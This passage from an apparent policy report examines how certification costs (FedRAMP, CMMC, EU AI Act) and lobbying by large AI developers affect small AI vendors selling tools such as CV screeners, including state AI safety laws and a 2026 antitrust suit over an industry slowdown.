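Nearly 100 more products had started the process. The companies Will names, such as Perplexity, OpenAI, Google and Cisco, are much larger than a ten-person firm, but the list of certified products isn't broken down by company size, so it is too early to tell whether small vendors have benefited.

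Class A could matter most to small vendors. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes how well a firm's security controls worked over several months. Business customers often ask for this report, so a small vendor may already have it. Once a federal customer starts using the product, the vendor has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, so it pays the larger bill after its first federal sale instead of before. An agency might still want Class C for a tool that stores thousands of CVs, because the old programme's lightest version excluded services that hold personal data.

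Agencies can also remove the circular requirement themselves. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs told its buyers that a cloud vendor doesn't need an existing certificate to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A small vendor can then wait until it has a customer before paying for certification.

Official announcements give the redesign more credit than it has earned so far. GSA (2025) announced 114 authorisations by July 2025, more than double the total for the whole previous year. By the end of that fiscal year there were 144, 131 of them through the old process. The increase came mostly from staff dropping other work to clear the backlog, which also cut the final review to under 30 days. This helped companies that had already found a sponsor and paid an assessor.

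### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate

The Defense Department's scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers a contractor's own computer networks, whatever the contractor sells. Level 2, for firms that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information, has 110 security requirements.

In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years and a larger firm about $118,000. Because the cost is nearly fixed, it comes to 3.5% of annual sales for a firm selling $1 million a year and 0.04% for one selling $100 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because the department reasoned that firms already had to meet them under existing contracts.

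The scheme also had too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that about 100 were available in May 2026, while experts thought thousands were needed. The department had expected more than 76,000 firms to need an outside assessment eventually. Over a three-year cycle, 100 assessors would each have to complete about one assessment every working day.

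Outside cybersecurity certification was due to become a general requirement for defence contractors on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Pentagon halted that phase and began a 60-day review, but firms must still assess themselves (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The decision followed complaints about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026), *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*.

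The suspension saves a small firm the assessor's fee but leaves the department relying on each contractor's own word. It also penalises firms that had already paid for a certificate, since they now compete with rivals that don't need one.

Evidence on who has a certificate is thin. In a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out these assessments, most defence contractors either had Level 2 or were continuing towards it despite the pause (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two other surveys, which found that contractors were growing more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it fell behind. All three surveys came from companies that sell security or compliance services. Like the surveys of AI start-ups, they miss any firm that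 gave up because of the cost.

### Selling through a larger company

A small vendor can avoid much of this expense by using a larger company's approvals. It can run its product on a cloud platform that already has federal authorisation, such as Microsoft's Azure. The platform's certificate covers requirements such as the physical security of the data centre, so the vendor has to prove only that its own additions comply. CSET counted 827 contracts that mentioned Azure, and any contractor can build on the platform, not just Microsoft. Palantir's FedStart programme goes further by running other companies' software inside Palantir's own approved environment.

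The other way is to work under a company that already holds a contract. Agencies often order from lists of vendors with prices agreed in advance, and a firm that isn't on any list can sell through one that is. GovWin IQ advises small AI firms to form such partnerships.

Whether this is worth it depends mostly on how much the vendor expects to sell to the government. Suppose, for example, that the larger company keeps 30% of the vendor's federal sales. If the vendor got its own certificate instead, assume it would spend $120,000 a year on maintenance, the middle of Quzara's range, and spread the initial cost over five years.

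| Initial cost of own authorisation | Cost per year | Federal sales at which it becomes cheaper than paying 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $367,000 (assessor only) | $193,000 | $640,000 a year |
| $1.55 million (GAO's average) | $430,000 | $1.4 million a year |
| $3 million (GAO's small business) | $720,000 | $2.4 million a year |

At the average cost, the ten-person company would need federal sales larger than its entire current revenue before its own certificate paid off, so it would almost certainly choose the larger partner.

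Selling through a partner that hosts its product would cost a small firm more than 30% of the price. Because the partner deals with the agency, the small firm may never build the direct contracting record that helps win the next contract. Moving to another host would require repeating much of the security work. The partner also learns which products agencies want and could launch its own.

A company that sells a hiring tool also needs access to the applications the tool has scored. If the host or the agency won't release them, the company can't check how its tool treats different groups, even if the platform is secure.

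A vendor also depends on its suppliers' standing with the government. Early in 2026 the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Denford and colleagues describe the decision as effectively ending the company's federal work. A small firm that had built a federal product on Anthropic's model would probably have had to switch suppliers and test everything again. By November, some Anthropic products were again awaiting FedRAMP certification.

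Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has listed the outside services that each product relies on and shown which are certified. This helps agencies judge risk, but it also pressures small vendors to choose large suppliers that are already certified.

Selling through another company also distorts the purchasing records. When a small developer sells through Palantir or Booz Allen, the contract appears under the larger company's name, and when a small reseller supplies a large company's software, the sale is recorded as a success for small business.

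### What the government tells its buyers

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells agencies how to buy AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the memorandum recommends that agencies ask vendors for clear licensing terms, transparent prices, and data and models that the agency can move to another vendor. It requires agencies to include contract terms on lock-in and on who owns the government's data, and to authorise an AI system before using it.

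These terms reduce switching costs, which should help new vendors replace old ones, but they could also be hard for small vendors to meet. The ten-person company can promise to hand over an agency's scores, settings and logs in a standard format, but not a language model that it only licenses. A vendor that owns its model, or built on an open one, could promise to hand over the model too.

The memo's advice on testing could help small vendors more. It encourages agencies to try products before awarding a contract, and any independent evaluation should use data that resemble the real work and that the vendor has never seen. An agency could give three CV screeners the same 5,000 past applications and compare the results. An unknown company could beat a famous one in this test, which would cost the vendors little and be harder to pass with good paperwork alone.

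GAO's study suggests agencies are not ready to do this consistently. Its auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, too few to represent the government as a whole. They found that agencies lacked technical experts to judge proposals. Officials working on an automated benefits tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet.

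The fastest ways of buying left the least room for testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, but it couldn't run a new competition and still meet its deadlines. It ordered from an existing contract instead, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the product after the award. This route favours vendors already on a list, and in this case it also produced weaker evidence about the product.

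Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite images, took a better approach. Its officials gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. A vendor that can't afford to bid for the whole project might be able to afford a trial, and the agency learns which product works.

None of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicide risk in survey answers because it didn't improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost, but the staff didn't document any lessons for the department's other suicide prevention projects. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect and share such lessons, and the agencies agreed. Sharing results would help small vendors with good products, because a success at one agency could then count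 as evidence at the next.

### Discounts from large firms

Other federal policies work against the memo's aim of a competitive market. Executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to consolidate common purchases in GSA and to buy commercial products where possible. Under the resulting OneGov strategy, GSA announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the first year of their chatbots for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

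A small vendor can't match that price because what it charges for a chatbot or document tool has to cover its model fees. Large firms can hope to earn the money back when agencies renew. By then, switching costs may keep an agency from leaving, which is the lock-in that M-25-22 is supposed to prevent. GovWin IQ lists consolidation under OneGov among the main risks to small AI firms.

In July 2025 the Defense Department also directly chose four large, leading AI companies for agreements worth up to $200 million each, under a type of deal largely exempt from normal purchasing rules. Congress created these deals partly to attract companies that don't usually work with the government. By GovWin IQ's count, small firms won $22 million in AI work under such agreements over the whole period counted.

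For a CV screener the threat is less direct, because a general chatbot isn't a hiring system. But an agency that already has ChatGPT for almost nothing may see no reason to pay for a separate tool to summarise applications. It would then be using a product that nobody had tested for ranking candidates fairly.

### Does concentration follow certification?

Certification probably determines whether many small vendors can sell cloud software to the government at all, but it is less likely to explain why large firms hold most of the contract value. Contract size alone explains much of that. About 99% of the potential value is at the Defense Department, where the average AI contract has a ceiling of $69 million. Only a large company could take on the contracts that make up most of that value, whatever the paperwork cost.

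The timing also counts against certification as the main cause of large firms' consolidation between 2023 and 2026. During those years FedRAMP became faster, and the Pentagon never made outside assessment a general requirement. If certificates were the main obstacle, small firms should have gained ground or at least held steady as that obstacle shrank. Instead, the number of smaller contractors fell in fiscal 2025, when FedRAMP approved a record number of services. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a product approved in 2025 may not win its first contract until 2026 or later, and small contractors could have left for reasons unrelated to AI.

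The effects of incumbency are harder to separate from those of assurance requirements. Agencies awarded a significant number of AI contracts without competition, which Denford and colleagues attribute to a belief that only the chosen firm could do the work. Under the old FedRAMP, a vendor also needed an agency that knew it well enough to sponsor it. So some firms have certificates because they were already established, and the certificates then help them stay ahead.

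Purchasing records are nearly useless for measuring the effect of discounts. A $1 agreement adds only $1 to a large firm's total, even if it leads a whole department to stop considering competing products. Market concentration measured by contract value would not reflect this until the price rose.

Small firms do better in the research awards that the law reserves for them than in other AI purchases, where they win about a fifth of spending. This gap is the strongest evidence that certification matters, because small firms often don't need FedRAMP while they are still developing a prototype. But the reservation would help them win more research awards even if certification were free.

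A better test would compare small firms' shares of cloud and on-site AI contracts of similar size, because FedRAMP applies to cloud services but not to software that an agency runs entirely on its own machines. If their share of, say, $500,000 contracts is far smaller for cloud-based AI than for AI installed at the agency, FedRAMP is a likely reason. If the shares are similar, something else is the cause.

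The new Class A offers another test, because researchers can see which companies enter and whether they reach Class B after their first federal sale. However, it is now harder to see which companies went on to sell, because in July 2026 FedRAMP removed from its public site the figures on how many agencies reuse each product's authorisation.

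## Who lobbied for which AI rules

Purchasing records show that large firms hold most of the value in federal AI contracts, but they don't show whether those firms asked for the rules that favour them. Lobbying records are better evidence of that.

A company can lobby for costly rules that it can afford and its rivals can't, as in Stigler's theory, or for weaker rules for itself. If large developers won costlier rules, the ten-person company with the CV screener would pay more to comply. Weaker rules might even reduce what it pays, but rejected job applicants would lose protection.

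A developer can avoid duties and shift them to the firms that build on its model by persuading legislators to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

A firm that wants to burden its rivals would probably support bills that cover small companies and oppose exempting them, while a firm that wants weak rules would probably oppose bills outright or ask for narrower definitions and voluntary codes.

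### Attempts to count capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers counted industry influence as capture only if it produced a policy that harmed the public interest, so lobbying for a good rule didn't count.

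Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers weren't seeking regulatory barriers to entry because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date now that developers have large commercial businesses. The other said that such barriers don't matter to firms spending a billion dollars on a training run, which fits the textbook model of markets that are already expensive to enter.

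A former congressional staffer gave a more plausible account of how a rule could shut out rivals. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Most interviewees didn't think industry had captured US policy at that point. The 17 interviews are evidence of what informed people feared, but they can't establish how often capture happens.

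*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) is a study led from Trinity College Dublin. The researchers searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to exaggerating what a product can do and breaking existing laws. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had been sharing with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final EU negotiations. Two people coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion.

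The researchers found 249 instances of capture. In 49 of the 100 articles, they also found a stock argument used to justify it. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Both are arguments for fewer rules, so the findings fit the second kind of capture better than the first. But none of the 27 mechanisms covers seeking a tougher law to burden rivals, so the researchers were unlikely to find much of that.

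The counts are also uncertain. Before discussing the articles, the two coders chose identical labels for 21 of them and shared no labels for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or how it affects rules.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the evidence cited in 2,664 comments that companies and others sent to US agencies in response to 40 federal requests about AI. It found little support in the comments for the fear that firms swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

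The study measures what commenters cited, not what they wanted or whether they got it. It also excludes attachments shorter than two pages. A ten-person firm with no policy staff is more likely to send a short comment, so the sample may miss many of the smallest companies.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some. OpenAI had already lobbied against treating such models as high-risk, arguing in a 2022 paper to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. TIME magazine obtained and published the paper.

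In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of statutory duties. European start-ups had also pressed for this, most visibly the French developer Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision to exempt it. Others described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold that defines the most advanced models.

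After negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023, the start-up association France Digitale and the trade group DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Act would regulate the technology and not just its uses.

The final text kept duties for model developers but made them light for most. Developers must supply documentation, though many open models are exempt, and the stricter safety duties apply only to the most capable models. Companies that wanted lighter rules therefore got part of what they asked for.

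Regulating only uses would have been worse for the ten-person company. The company would still have had all the duties of a high-risk system's provider, but its supplier would have owed it less information. A start-up association that asks for rules on uses alone may be speaking for members that train models, at the expense of those that license them.

Lobbying continued after the Act became law. A voluntary code of practice spells out the duties of model developers, and Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that its drafters weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Most large developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. In July 2025, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Airbus, Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for tools such as CV screeners.

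### Two bills in California

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a protest letter from more than 100 founders. The founders' companies were far below the bill's threshold. Their more serious objection was that developers might stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible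 for what others did with those models.

Anthropic at first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of them, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, backed the bill. It covered only the largest models, which spared small firms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous.

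Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less of developers. They had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code or with a federal agreement instead, and trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill.

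Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and limited the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Burnat and Davidson's model, independent audits reduced harm more than any other measure.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces how legislators also weakened a less famous California bill, which required developers to disclose their training data. Opponents argued that disclosure could hinder competition and that some terms were too vague. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and later limited the bill to generative AI. They also applied the duty only to a system's original developer, even where another firm had modified the system, which helped small firms that build on other companies' models.

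### New York and the fight over state laws

New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models. Andreessen Horowitz attacked it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that its fines put smaller companies at risk, although few small companies could have reached the spending threshold.

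Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended act while asking for a federal law.

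Many in the industry preferred to stop the states from legislating at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal pre-emption, under which national law would override state rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the moratorium, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as too blunt in a New York Times article. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. In December supporters tried again, without success, to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

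Small vendors have mixed interests in federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The California and New York laws don't apply to a ten-person company, so overriding them would save it nothing. But Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, covered AI used in hiring, and complying with a different AI hiring law in every state would cost a small vendor a far larger share of its revenue than it would cost a large one. Large developers and small vendors could therefore both sincerely want pre-emption.

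### How much the companies spend

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the campaign group Issue One, Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, compiled these totals:

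| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Google or its parent, Alphabet | $3.6 million | $5.3 million | – |
| Microsoft | $2 million | About $3 million | – |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | About $4.7 million | $4.4 million or $6.1 million | About $7.5 million |

The two figures in the bottom row come from different counts. Issue One's amounts for the three companies total $4.4 million, but POGO's growth rate of 23% implies $6.1 million. One count may include outside lobbying firms' reports as well as the companies' own. By Issue One's count, each of the three spent less than $2 million that quarter, at most about a third of what Meta spent. But their combined spending in July–September was 61% higher than a year earlier, according to POGO, while Meta's barely changed.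 The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total includes payments from any client with an interest in AI, so it is a poor measure of lobbying by AI developers alone.

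Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and dark money groups don't have to name their donors.

The donors are divided over AI regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state rules. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a New York congressional primary in which groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him and Leading the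 Future attacked him.

### The case for fearing a moat

The R Street Institute makes the fullest argument that safety rules will end up protecting incumbents. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The theory can apply even if the advocates are sincere and the developers don't conspire with them.

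According to this argument, intense competition gives AI companies a reason to want the state to hold back their competitors. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with others close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. These companies also have technical knowledge that legislators lack and, unlike founders who haven't yet started a company, already employ lobbyists.

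This explains why an incumbent might want a costly rule, but the article names no AI law that an incumbent obtained in this way. R Street's preferred alternative, private governance by groups such as standards bodies and insurers, is also open to capture. Large firms can afford to sit on every committee, and Birhane and colleagues list standard-setting by industry groups as a mechanism of capture.

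The four fights mostly support the view that large firms want lighter rules. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the big investors opposed bills, sought to override them, or asked for voluntary codes. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose models. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator partly because industry might capture it, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

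Anthropic is the main exception, because it has supported several bills and paid to elect their supporters. Earle reported that some members of Congress suspect it wants to shut out competitors. But the laws it endorsed exempt small developers and don't apply to application vendors, so they can't have raised the ten-person company's costs directly.

Such laws could still hurt larger rivals, especially those that release open models, because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have downloaded. If strict duties made open models scarcer, the ten-person company would have fewer alternatives to a large supplier. This is the most credible way rules for frontier developers could lock in incumbents. The California and New York laws are probably too light to have that effect, since they mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents.

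### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Amodei acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle, and wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies or at least allow them.

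Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

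Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. An objection to the lobbying would be hard to win under US law. In a 1961 case, the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken antitrust law by campaigning for legislation that hurt truckers, even though they wanted to damage these competitors. So an antitrust suit can challenge a private agreement between rivals, but usually not the lobbying that theories of regulatory capture are about.

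The plaintiffs must also prove an agreement. Courts don't treat similar public statements by competitors as enough proof on their own, and here the main exchange was an essay and three public replies.

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that seek new regulations and an exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion and named no company (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *AI & Antitrust*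 (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, presents a debate over whether existing antitrust law allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

A joint slowdown by the leading developers would not add to the ten-person company's paperwork, and the company would have to retest its tool less often if its supplier released new models less often. Smaller developers outside the agreement would have more time to catch up. The slowdown would threaten competition if the leaders then asked the government to impose the same pace on everyone, because that would preserve their lead.

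### What the records can't show about motive

A US lobbying report gives a company's total spending for the quarter, lists the bills and subjects its lobbyists discussed, and names the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It doesn't record whether the company supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on lobbying about export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. That total doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the standards to be strict.

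Companies state their positions in public letters, but they choose what to publish. Wei and colleagues noted that many firms support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A firm can also endorse a bill while its trade association opposes it, and the largest members often have the most influence over the association's positions.

Even a full record of what each company asked for would not show why it asked. A company that fears what its models could do would support a law requiring safety plans, and so would one that already writes such plans and wants its competitors to bear the same expense. A bill's passage doesn't reveal the companies' motives either, since legislators may have passed it for their own reasons.

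Large developers' treatment of the small firms that depend on them would be better evidence of their motives than their lobbying. A supplier that campaigns for safety rules can make compliance cheaper for its customers by sharing its test results and offering a standard version of the written agreement that the AI Act requires. If it withholds this help while selling its own hiring tool, small vendors will have good reason to doubt its motives.

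## Lighter duties for small firms and their side effects

Legislators can lighten the duties on small vendors so that these firms don't have to depend on a supplier's goodwill. Legislators can exempt firms below a size limit, keep the standard but accept simpler proof of meeting it, or lower the fees and fines that small firms pay.

If the law exempted the ten-person company, only general discrimination law would protect rejected job applicants. Simpler proof of compliance would not reduce their protection as long as the shorter file still contained the bias tests. Lower assessment fees would not reduce it either, but lower fines would weaken the company's reason to comply.

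### What EU law offers

The EU lets small firms prove compliance more simply and charges them lower fees, but it does not exempt them from the AI Act's main high-risk duties. A hiring tool is high-risk whatever the size of the firm that sells it.

The European Union's 2026 amendments let a small provider cover the nine headings of its technical documentation "in a simplified manner", but only on a form that the Commission must design. The law sets no deadline for the form, so a small provider should plan to prepare the full documentation until the form exists.

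The German AI Association (2026), which had lobbied for relief, warned that a form that requires too little information would undermine the assessment and hurt the firms that need a credible result. It wanted assessors and small firms to help write the form.

Every provider may scale its quality management procedures to its size. SMEs may also meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, which the Commission must describe in guidelines, but only if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU's definition of an SME, another company usually becomes a partner when it holds 25% of the shares, although venture capital funds can often hold more without becoming partners. If an HR software firm bought 30% of the ten-person company, the company would lose this option even though its staff and product hadn't changed.

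Article 62 of the Act requires assessors to reduce their fees for SMEs in line with each firm's size and market. This saves nothing for the ten-person company, which assesses its own tool, but it could help a small maker of face recognition software that needs a notified body.

The 2026 amendments extended some of this relief to small mid-caps:

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
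| Quality procedures scaled to size | Yes | Yes, now named in the law |
| Simplified parts of the quality system | Yes, without partner or linked firms (before 2026, only below ten staff) | No |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for most breaches | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| Lower maximum fine for banned uses of AI | Yes | No |

The German AI Association supported the extension because a firm that hires quickly can outgrow SME status and lose its relief "overnight", before it has built a compliance team. The EU's SME definition is less abrupt, since a firm normally keeps its status until it has exceeded the limits for two years in a row. But the AI Act refers only to the article that sets the limits, not the one with the two-year rule, so it is unclear whether AI vendors can rely on that rule.

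According to Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending the relief to mid-caps. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying its changes were technical. BEUC has a point about affordability, since a firm with sales of €100 million could comply for a fraction of a percent of its revenue. The better argument for including mid-caps is that a firm shouldn't lose all its relief when it hires its 250th employee.

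### Which of the company's costs shrink

| Cost for the ten-person company | Relief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the product file | Simplified form | Less writing, but the same tests behind it |
| Setting up the quality system | Scaled and simplified procedures | Probably the largest one-off saving |
| Employee who runs the quality system | None directly | Falls only if simpler procedures take fewer hours |
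| Information security | None | Unchanged |
| Bias tests and test data | None | Unchanged |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Template for the monitoring plan, open to firms of any size | Small saving |
| Retesting when the supplier changes the model | None | Unchanged |
| Outside assessment | Lower fees | No saving, because the company assesses itself |

If the simplified form and procedures halved the cost of setting up and documenting the quality system and writing the product file, the company would save €26,000–53,000 under the CEPS formula, or 17–25% of its first-year costs. It would save almost nothing in later years, when most of the money goes to the employee and testing. If simpler procedures made that employee's job half-time, the company would save another €31,000 every year. The guidelines on the quality system therefore matter more to the company than the form does.

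The trade group ACT (The App Association, 2026) welcomed the amendments but pointed out that a later deadline doesn't lower the cost of complying. It had asked for templates and support tools, and said the EU had mostly changed the legal text instead. Niestadt reports that SMEs in the Commission's consultation also asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes.

### When the fine is smaller than the bill

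For most breaches, the Act caps fines on an SME or small mid-cap at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. The ten-person company, with sales of €1 million, therefore risks at most €30,000 per fine.

By the CEPS formula, complying would cost the company €79,000–92,000 a year after the more expensive first year. Even if it were certain to be caught, one fine would cost it less than a year of compliance. The same is true of any vendor with sales below about €3 million, but not of small mid-caps, because a 3% fine on sales of €100 million is €3 million, far more than compliance costs.

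The company has other reasons to comply. An authority can fine it for several separate breaches or order the tool off the market. If the company thought it had a 10% chance each year of losing a year's sales, the expected loss would be €100,000, slightly more than its yearly compliance cost. Customers might also leave after a public finding. But these deterrents depend on inspections, and a national authority with few staff will probably inspect the largest vendors first.

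The cap could therefore hurt careful small vendors. If a careless competitor risks a fine of only €30,000 for a false file, buyers can learn less from either firm's CE mark. A better cap would protect firms that make honest mistakes but not firms that never run the tests, for example by setting the maximum fine no lower than what the firm saved by not complying.

### Three American laws with high thresholds

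California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 exempt firms below thresholds that few companies in the world reach. The texts are in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
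|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having reasonable grounds to believe it occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
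| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois and New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as considerably shorter than California's.

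The ten-person company is outside all three laws because it doesn't train a frontier model. Even fine-tuning a small model on 20,000 CVs would use roughly one 30-millionth of the threshold amount of computing.

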